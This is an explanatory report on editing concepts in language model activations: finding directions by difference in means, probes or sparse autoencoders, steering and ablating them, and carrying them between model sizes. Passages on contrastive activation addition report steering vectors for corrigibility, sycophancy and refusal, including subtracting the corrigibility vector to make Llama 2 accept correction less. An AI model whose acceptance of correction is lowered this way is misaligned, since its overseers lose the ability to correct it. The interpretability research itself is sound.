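# Adding and removing concepts in language model activations, and whether the edits carry over between model sizes

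## What it means to edit a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with access to the running model can change partway through the computation. Activation editing changes them to make a chosen concept, such as positive sentiment or the Chinese language, stronger or weaker in the output. A researcher works out how the activations differ when the concept is present, then adds that difference or removes it. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so it lasts only while the researcher applies it. Most of the published work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

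### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a model family Meta released in 2024, is old but still a standard test subject for activation editing. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and one token covers an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English text, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

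The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture in question throughout, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In symbols, with $h_l$ for the total on entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ for what that layer computes,

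$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

In this report, an activation is the value of this running total for one token at one layer. The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, and a researcher can edit any of them.

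Editing is easy because the residual stream is additive. Every layer already adds a vector to the stream, so an edit can do the same, and all later layers then use the altered total. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information, so an edit may not survive to the final layer.

### Concepts as directions

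A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving an activation along a concept's direction strengthens that concept in the activation.

The idea that a direction can stand for a concept is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

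*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis for language models as $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, where the activation $h$ is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a mixing desk, with the model setting thousands of sliders for each input. However, a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which concepts use directions that are only nearly at right angles and few concepts are active at once. If this is correct, pushing along one direction will generally disturb others a little, which is one reason to expect side effects from any edit.

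The survey's examples include a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia models, one for truthfulness in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified this last direction, the model wrote more about the bridge.

But the strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a single direction, is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as "two days after Monday". A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can stand for "later in the week". The circle still lies in a plane within the space, so Engels and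 colleagues call it linear in a looser sense.

The circle of weekdays is less smooth than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. They found nothing represented in the gaps between days. Time of day would be the natural candidate, but naming a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Moving an activation halfway between two concepts may therefore not produce a concept halfway between them.

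That leaves the weak form, that some concepts are directions. It is almost impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always say that a failed concept wasn't one of the "some". They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts, and their examples show why. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a company and its chief executive. The difference correlates with how often the two names occur together in the training data. Linear structure also tends to be clearest in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this.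 So finding a direction in one model is a reason to look for one in the next, but only weak evidence that it exists there.

### Reading, adding and removing

We start with a concept direction $w$, scaled to length 1. (The next section covers how to compute one; the simplest way is to average the activations on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.) We can use $w$ in three ways.

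Reading a concept means measuring how far an activation $h$ extends along the direction $w$, given by $w^\top h$. A classifier that does this is called a probe, and it changes nothing in the model. Adding a concept, or steering, replaces $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w$, where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the activation and $a$ is the strength as a fraction of that length. Removing a concept, or ablation, replaces $h$ with $h - (w^\top h)\,w$, which removes the component along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

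A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let $w = (1, 0)$. Reading gives 3. Steering with strength 0.5 gives $(5.5, 4)$, and ablation gives $(0, 4)$. Steering with strength −1 gives $(-2, 4)$, so subtracting a concept isn't the same as removing it. Negative steering moves every activation of the same length by the same distance, even those that contained nothing of the concept, and can make the component along $w$ negative, whereas ablation always sets that component to zero.

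*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) contains one of the simplest examples of adding a concept. The added vector is the average activation on Chinese Wikipedia articles minus the average on English ones, both at layer 16. Adding it to the activations of an English text at that layer often makes the model predict a Chinese character as the next token.

A direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for changing it, for two reasons. First, a probe can pick up information that the later layers never use, so Lee and colleagues treat "the model represents this" and "the model uses this" as separate claims. Second, even when the model both represents and uses the concept, the best directions for reading and steering differ. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions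 for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction for reading was not the best for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept they tried.

### Why not just ask the model?

Researchers can make a model's text more cheerful by fine-tuning, prompting or steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by what they alter: fine-tuning alters the weights, prompting alters the input, and steering alters the activations computed as the model runs. Fine-tuning needs a training run and is hard to undo, while prompts and activation edits are easy to remove. Editing activations also gives researchers finer control over the intervention than prompting does, because they choose the direction, strength, layer and token position, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes.

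More control over the intervention hasn't produced better results, though. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with steering vectors on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each text a combined score from 0 to 4 for expressing the concept, following the instructions and being fluent. On Gemma 2 9B, a plain prompt averaged 3.10, a difference-in-means vector 1.98 and a specially trained vector 2.56. The gap was small for broad goals such as "be enthusiastic", where the two vectors scored 2.76 and 2.94 and prompts scored roughly 3. For exact goals, such as including the word "hooray", the difference-in-means vector's score fell to 0.07.

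Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a plausible explanation for part of the gap between prompting and steering. They treat a prompt as an activation edit, since it changes the activations of the tokens that follow. They find that it changes the activations of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce.

Activation editing is useful even if it is no better than prompting at producing cheerful text. Much of its value is experimental, because if changing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction plays some part in producing that behaviour. Removing a concept is also awkward to do with a prompt, since an instruction to avoid a topic has to mention the topic.

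### Families, sizes and versions

Developers usually release models in families: several sizes with much the same architecture and training data. The name normally gives the parameter count, so Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the weights that training sets and that then stay fixed, whereas activations are different for every input. Two other numbers matter more for editing. Depth is the number of layers, and width is how many numbers there are in one activation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these figures:

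| Model | Depth (layers) | Width (numbers per activation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 |

The parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, which is why a model with nearly nine times the parameters is only twice as wide.

Each size also comes in two versions. The base model has only had pre-training, which for Llama 3 meant predicting the next token across about 15 trillion tokens of text. It continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version, which Meta labels "Instruct", is the base model after further training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. This post-training changes the weights but not the model's depth or width. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same depth and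 width for Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version. It counts 33 layers where Meta counts 32, presumably because it includes the embedding, so layer numbers from different papers can differ by one.

### Why a vector doesn't fit another model

Suppose someone has a good sentiment vector from Llama 3 8B and wants to use it in the 70B model. The vector has 4,096 numbers and the larger model's activations have 8,192, so the two can't be added. Padding the vector with zeros wouldn't help, because the 17th number in one model doesn't correspond to the 17th number in the other.

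A concept vector from one model may not work in another because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. But every concept direction has moved, so a vector from before the rotation no longer matches its concept. Similarly, nothing makes two separately trained models settle on the same axes, even if they have the same width, as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B do (4,096). If their axes are unrelated, a vector pasted from one into the other works about as well as a random one, which in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the right direction. A base model and its Instruct version share a starting point, so pasting between them is at least worth trying.

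The scale of activations also differs between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, the average variance per dimension among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so the standard deviations differed by a factor of 600 to 800. An edit large enough to break the Llama model might have no noticeable effect on Gemma, so it's better to state an edit's strength as a fraction of the activation's own length. Layer numbers also need converting between models of different depths. Sadeghi and Becker worked about 44% of the way through each model, at layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma.

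Translating a concept vector might make it work in another model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, and Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, run the same texts through two models and fit a map (a matrix plus an offset) from one model's activations to the other's. They then apply the map to the concept vector. In one of Bello and colleagues' examples, a "dogs" vector translated from Gemma 2B made Gemma 9B turn a sentence about religion into one about a dog-catcher.

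An edit can carry over from an 8B model to a 70B model in two ways. The method carries over if a researcher can repeat the whole procedure on the 70B model's own activations and get a vector that works as well as the 8B one did. The vector itself carries over if the researcher can find it once, in the 8B model, and use a translated version in the 70B model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests transfer between 110 pairs of models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

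If a vector translated from a smaller model works in a larger one, the larger model must have a direction that works, though the original method might not have found it there. If the translated vector fails, the larger model may still have a working direction of its own that the map between the models missed.

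## Finding the direction that stands for a concept

Methods for finding a concept direction differ in how many texts they need, which layer and token they take activations from, and what they do with those activations, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises. Most start from texts with the concept and texts without it. Sparse autoencoders instead learn thousands of directions from ordinary text, and someone then has to work out what each one stands for.

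### Prompt pairs and averages

The cheapest method needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted one activation from the other:

$$v = h(p_+) - h(p_-),$$

where $h(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces at the chosen layer. This takes no labelled data and no training. But the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the prompts, and "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and in how common they are as well as in sentiment. A single pair gives no way to tell these apart.

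With many texts, the differences that have nothing to do with the concept tend to cancel. The difference in means is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the pair differences gives the same vector. A popular version, contrastive activation addition, uses each multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. It reads the activation at that letter.

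Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the difference in means is the best single shift in one sense. If we add the same vector $v$ to every activation without the concept, $v = \Delta\mu$ brings them closest to their partners with the concept, in average squared distance. The proof is short. Write $d$ for the difference within a pair. Then

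$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d - \Delta\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta\mu - v\rVert^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $v$. The theorem is about where the activations land, though, so it can't guarantee the strongest effect on what the model writes.

Im and Li's experiments do support the same conclusion. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards seven behaviours, and the difference in means worked best for all seven. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the model gave the target answer an average probability of 86% with the difference in means, 79% with a classifier's direction and 64% with a principal component. The test questions were multiple-choice, in the same format as the training pairs, which is about the easiest way to test a steering vector.

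### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), the researchers compute it from the pair differences $d_i$ and call it the "reading vector":

$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(w^\top d_i).$$

The first principal component of the pair differences can miss the concept because variance measures spread around the average difference, and the average difference is what we are looking for. Suppose half of the pair differences are $(3, 1)$ and half are $(-3, 1)$. The concept moves every pair up by 1, so the difference in means is $(0, 1)$, but the first principal component is $(1, 0)$, at right angles to it. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by the same vector, there would be no variance and no component to find. In their corrigibility data, the component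 was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated the two kinds of answer.

*Representation Engineering* partly avoids this problem for behaviours by flipping the sign of every other difference, which turns a constant shift into variance. This works only if nothing else in the pairs varies more than the concept does.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a direction found by principal component analysis reliably switches a model's output language, across model families and sizes. Language is presumably one of the largest differences two texts can have, so it suits this method unusually well.

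### Probes

Researchers usually train a linear probe by logistic regression, which models the probability that the concept is present as

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and $w$ then serves as the concept direction. The difference in means depends only on the two averages, but $w$ also depends on how the activations are spread around them, so the two directions can be quite different.

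### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\top h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f$ lists how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each feature has two vectors: a column of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects it, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the feature contributes to the activation. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses the encoder vector for reading and the decoder vector for steering.

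The training needs no labelled texts, but the resulting features have no names. An automatic pipeline usually writes a short description of each feature based on texts that activate it, and an inaccurate description makes the direction less useful. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Why the best probe can be a poor push

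For reading a concept, we want a direction along which the two classes are far apart compared with the scatter inside each class. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the activations vary among texts of the same class. The direction with the best ratio is the Fisher discriminant,

$$w_{\text{F}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better than the Fisher discriminant, and logistic regression approaches the same direction as the amount of data grows. The Fisher discriminant and the difference in means give the same direction if the scatter is equal in all directions, but real activations scatter very unevenly. Closed-form concept erasure also depends on the covariance.

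A two-dimensional example shows what happens then. Let

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first number tracks the length of the text and the second tracks sentiment. On average, positive and negative reviews differ only in the second number. But among reviews of the same sentiment, length varies a lot, and longer reviews tend to have a higher second number. The Fisher discriminant is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = (-2, 4)$, which is proportional to $(-1, 2)$. The probe subtracts some of the length to cancel the noise that length adds to the second number.

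This works well for reading. Along $(0, 1)$, the class averages are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 0.87, and along $(-1, 2)$, they are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1. A standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For bell-shaped classes, the AUROC is 0.79 along $(0, 1)$ and 0.92 along $(-1, 2)$.

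But pushing an activation along $(-1, 2)$ also lowers the length number, although positive reviews in this example are no shorter than negative ones. The negative weight on length corrects for noise, but pushing along the probe treats it as part of the concept. Multiplying the probe by the covariance undoes the correction and gives $\Sigma_W(-1, 2)^\top = (0, 0.5)^\top$. So texts with high probe scores differ from other texts along $(0, 1)$ rather than along the probe.

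*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) calls this mismatch the omitted-variable term, a name taken from statistics. When one text scores higher than another on a probe, other parts of its activation usually differ too, and all of these differences affect the model's output. An edit along the probe direction changes the score but not those other parts. The paper's full formula has further terms for models that respond nonlinearly and for edits that vary from text to text.

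### The gap in real models

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For steering, a language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent, and the score combines the three grades. Wu and colleagues picked the best steering strength separately for each method and concept.

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
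|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference in means but steers less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects a concept greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse. None of these directions steers well compared with a plain prompt, which scored 0.894.

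Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found a similar gap with true and false statements in Llama 2 13B and 70B. They added a direction to the activations of a false statement and checked whether the model then labelled it true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statement as it is in true ones. They computed the directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish words. In the 13B model, the difference in means scored 0.77 and a logistic probe 0.13. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Across all their true/false training sets, the difference in means scored higher in 14 of 16 comparisons, but mostly by small margins in the 70B model.

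Part of that advantage comes from how Marks and Tegmark set the length of the push. They made each push just long enough to turn the average false statement into an average true one, as scored by the probe being tested. The further a probe's direction is from the difference in means, the shorter its push. A fair comparison has to hold constant something other than the probe's own score.

Sadeghi and Becker held every direction to the same small limit on side effects, which they measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes). They applied each direction as strongly as this limit allowed. The limit was the divergence that the difference in means caused at a strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma, whose activation vectors have far larger norms.

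The directions they compared run from the probe to the difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

In the example above, this gives $(-1,\, 2 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0$ this direction is the Fisher discriminant, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns towards $(0, 1)$. In a real model, when there are fewer texts than dimensions, the covariance estimate has no inverse, so $\lambda$ must be positive. Sadeghi and Becker state $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, plus the difference in means, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

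In all three models, and for both truthfulness and sentiment, probes worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was strongest at much larger values of $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, steering was measured by how much an edit widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. In Llama, the best probe widened this gap only 21% as much as the difference in means did, compared with 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

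The geometry explains most of this. The directions near the probe end were 63 to 76 degrees from the difference in means, compared with 27 degrees in the two-dimensional example. The budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong along them, which was too little to make up for the angle.

Sentiment looked like an exception, mostly because the directions were computed from different texts than the ones being steered. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means (99–111% of its effect), and a direction between the two did 27–56% better. These directions were computed from the first 120 words of each Yelp review, while the steering prompt was the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the difference in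 means. The advantage of the in-between direction vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. However, this change also left much shorter texts for estimating the directions.

Matching the texts for truthfulness produced an oddity of its own. They dropped an instruction from the prompt, and in Gemma the effect of the difference in means fell by two-thirds. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered 30% better than it did. Even there, steering worked best at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$ and probing at $\tau$ or below. That the two have different optima is therefore well supported in these three models, while the size of the penalty for steering with a probe depends a lot on the prompt. (When they translated directions between the models, probes also tended to keep more of their performance than steering directions did.)

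Averaging several probes can still give a useful steering direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks for a direction that controls which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follows, for example to write JSON or plain text. A covariance-corrected difference in means separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 for steering, and it caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530, and no single probe accounted for the gain. Presumably each probe corrects for noise specific to its own texts, and averaging cancels these corrections while keeping what the probes share.

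Sometimes no direction produces the intended change. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to make a model answer correctly more often, using methods including a probe, the difference in means and three trained adapters. The attempts changed the model's outputs but didn't consistently improve its accuracy on new questions. The tests were small, but a direction that predicts whether an answer will be right doesn't necessarily give the model the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

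### How many texts, and which ones

A difference in means needs few texts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from 500 pairs each, then again from random subsets. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the 500-pair vector, and the vector from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs. Wu and colleagues used 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

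Probes need more data or more care. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, and Sadeghi and Becker estimated theirs from 2,944 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training texts perfectly, whatever the labels, so a probe's accuracy is informative only on texts it wasn't trained on. Braun found behaviours whose two classes overlapped along the difference in means but separated completely along a trained probe. But this was on the training activations, with 1,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions, so it is weak evidence about the behaviours.

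Adding more texts doesn't help if the two sets differ in something besides the concept. In Wu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and the Gemma model under test wrote those without it, so a direction can also pick up which model wrote a text. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the same detection task, close to the scores of the best directions, so high scores there may mostly reflect word choice.

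The direction also depends on the format of the texts. Braun tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The formats gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but none steered clearly better than the others. A low cosine similarity between two vectors for one concept, even within one model, therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. The choice of token can also introduce a confound. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the full stop because the main components at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, for instance by grouping all statements that ended in "China".

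Marks and Tegmark give the clearest examples of confounded texts. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, and its two names also go together. "The city of Beijing is not in China" has the same two names but is false. A direction found from plain statements alone can therefore stand for "these names belong together" instead of truth. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction separating true from false plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles further into the model and lined up in later layers.

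One remedy is to mix statements with their opposites. This made probes more accurate on other topics, but its effect on steering was uneven. In the 13B model, adding negated city statements raised the steering score of the difference-in-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark don't know why.

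Passing a steering test doesn't rule out a confound either. Marks and Tegmark also computed the difference in means between texts ending in a likely word and texts ending in an unlikely one, using text unrelated to facts. In the 13B model, this direction scored 0.70 at getting false statements about Spanish words labeled as true, nearly as high as the direction from city statements. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in those Spanish statements, so the test can barely distinguish the two.

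Confounds can also change with model size. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. In Llama 2 70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, while smaller ones track surface features of the text. If so, the same texts and formula can give a direction for truth in a large model and for something more superficial in a small one.

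## Adding a concept

Once a researcher has a concept direction, adding it to an activation takes a line of code. Most of the work is choosing where to add it and how strongly. Several methods replace addition with another operation, such as rotation. Most of the early demonstrations date from 2023 and used models that are now old, but benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have tested several of the methods under the same conditions.

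### The basic procedure

Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 for cheerfulness. To get a cheerful answer, we choose a layer, the tokens to edit and a strength $c$. The model runs as usual up to that layer, where we replace the activation $h$ of each chosen token with

$$h' = h + c\lVert h\rVert u.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $u = (0, 1)$ and $c = 0.2$, the activation has length 5, the push has length $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, and $h' = (3, 5)$. The remaining layers then compute the next token from the edited activations. The model generates one token at a time, so we repeat the edit for each new token.

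Most papers instead give the strength as a multiplier $\alpha$ and add $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the raw difference between two averages. This corresponds to $c = \alpha\lVert v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. The same multiplier can be strong at one layer and weak at another because activations tend to get longer from layer to layer (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*). For example, an added vector of length 8 is 20% as long as an activation of length 40 but only 5% as long as one of length 160.

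No theory predicts the best layer, so researchers try many. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested every layer for seven behaviours. Layer 13 of 32 worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. In the early layers, the activations separated only by answer letter, A or B. Separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through, sometimes suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, it was missing at layer 9 and clear at layer 10, so a vector from layer 9 would have contained little about refusal.

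Papers also differ in which tokens they edit. Turner and colleagues add their vector near the start of the prompt, and the change reaches later tokens through attention. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs to every token after the prompt. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same method, but with the vector scaled to length 1 and added to all tokens, including those in the prompt. Two papers can therefore make quite different edits even if both report using contrastive activation addition with a multiplier of 2.

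### Vectors from prompts

Turner and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of adding a vector made from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the difference to the activations of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the edit. This was an easy test, since one such word counted as a success.

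Their results on sentiment were more modest. They had Llama 3 8B continue film reviews in the opposite tone. The share of negative reviews with a positive continuation rose from 42% to 67%, and the share of positive reviews with a negative continuation rose from 14% to 27%, but the text became somewhat less fluent. Panickssery and colleagues criticise the single-pair method as unreliable across behaviours and prompts.

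Averaging over hundreds of pairs gave better control. Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 2 13B Chat from 57% to 83% by adding the corrigibility vector, and lowered it to 45% by subtracting the vector. Six of their seven vectors increased the target behavior when added and decreased it when subtracted. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy either way.

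They also compared the vectors with a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour. The vector did better than the prompt for four behaviours and worse for three. Using both beat the prompt alone for five. These tests used multiple-choice questions in the same format as the training pairs, and results for difference-in-means vectors were much less favourable in later tests with free text.

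Adding a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same way for every input. *Representation Engineering* also tested "contrast vectors", which are computed separately for each input. The researchers ran the same text with two opposite prompts, such as one asking for honesty and one asking for dishonesty, and added the difference between the two activations. They found that contrast vectors controlled the model much better than fixed ones, but required extra computation for every text. When editing several layers, they computed and applied the vectors one layer at a time, starting from the earliest, because an edit at an early layer changes the activations at later ones.

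That paper also tested reading a concept from activations without changing them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B Chat gave the highest probability to the correct answer 29.9% of the time. Scoring the answers with a truth direction from the same model's activations identified the correct one 69.8% of the time. If the model has information that its answers don't reflect, adding such a direction to its activations might make its answers more accurate.

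### Editing a few attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to close this gap with a narrower edit. The attention part of each layer consists of many units called heads, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a truthfulness probe on every head in LLaMA 7B. The best of these probes was 83.3% accurate, while many were no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and edited the output $x$ of each one:

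$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's own direction for truthfulness and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. The strength $\alpha$ was 15, so the edit moved each edited head's output by 15 standard deviations. This is a large shift, but it was applied to only a minority of LLaMA 7B's 1,024 heads.

The main TruthfulQA score combines how truthful and how informative the answers are, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" is perfectly truthful. The edit raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, and from 30.5% to 43.5% in the original LLaMA 7B. But even in this early test, prompting did better than the edit on the original model. When Li and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 49.5%, and it scored 51.4% with both methods.

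The choice of direction also mattered here. With each direction at its own best strength, the difference in means scored 42.3%, the probe 34.8% and a random direction 31.2%. The later comparisons of reading and steering show the same pattern.

Since the push is the same for every token, Li and colleagues could also store it in the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. The edit is then permanent and requires no extra computation.

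### Clamping and rotation

Addition pushes an activation even if it already contains plenty of the concept. Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature avoids this by setting the feature to a chosen level. If the feature's current activity is $f$, its decoder vector is $d$ and the chosen level is $k$, then

$$h' = h + (k - f)\,d.$$

Suppose $d = (0, 1)$ and the feature's activity is the second number of the activation. Clamping the activity to 6 moves $(3, 4)$ by 2 and $(3, 0)$ by 6, so both end up at $(3, 6)$.

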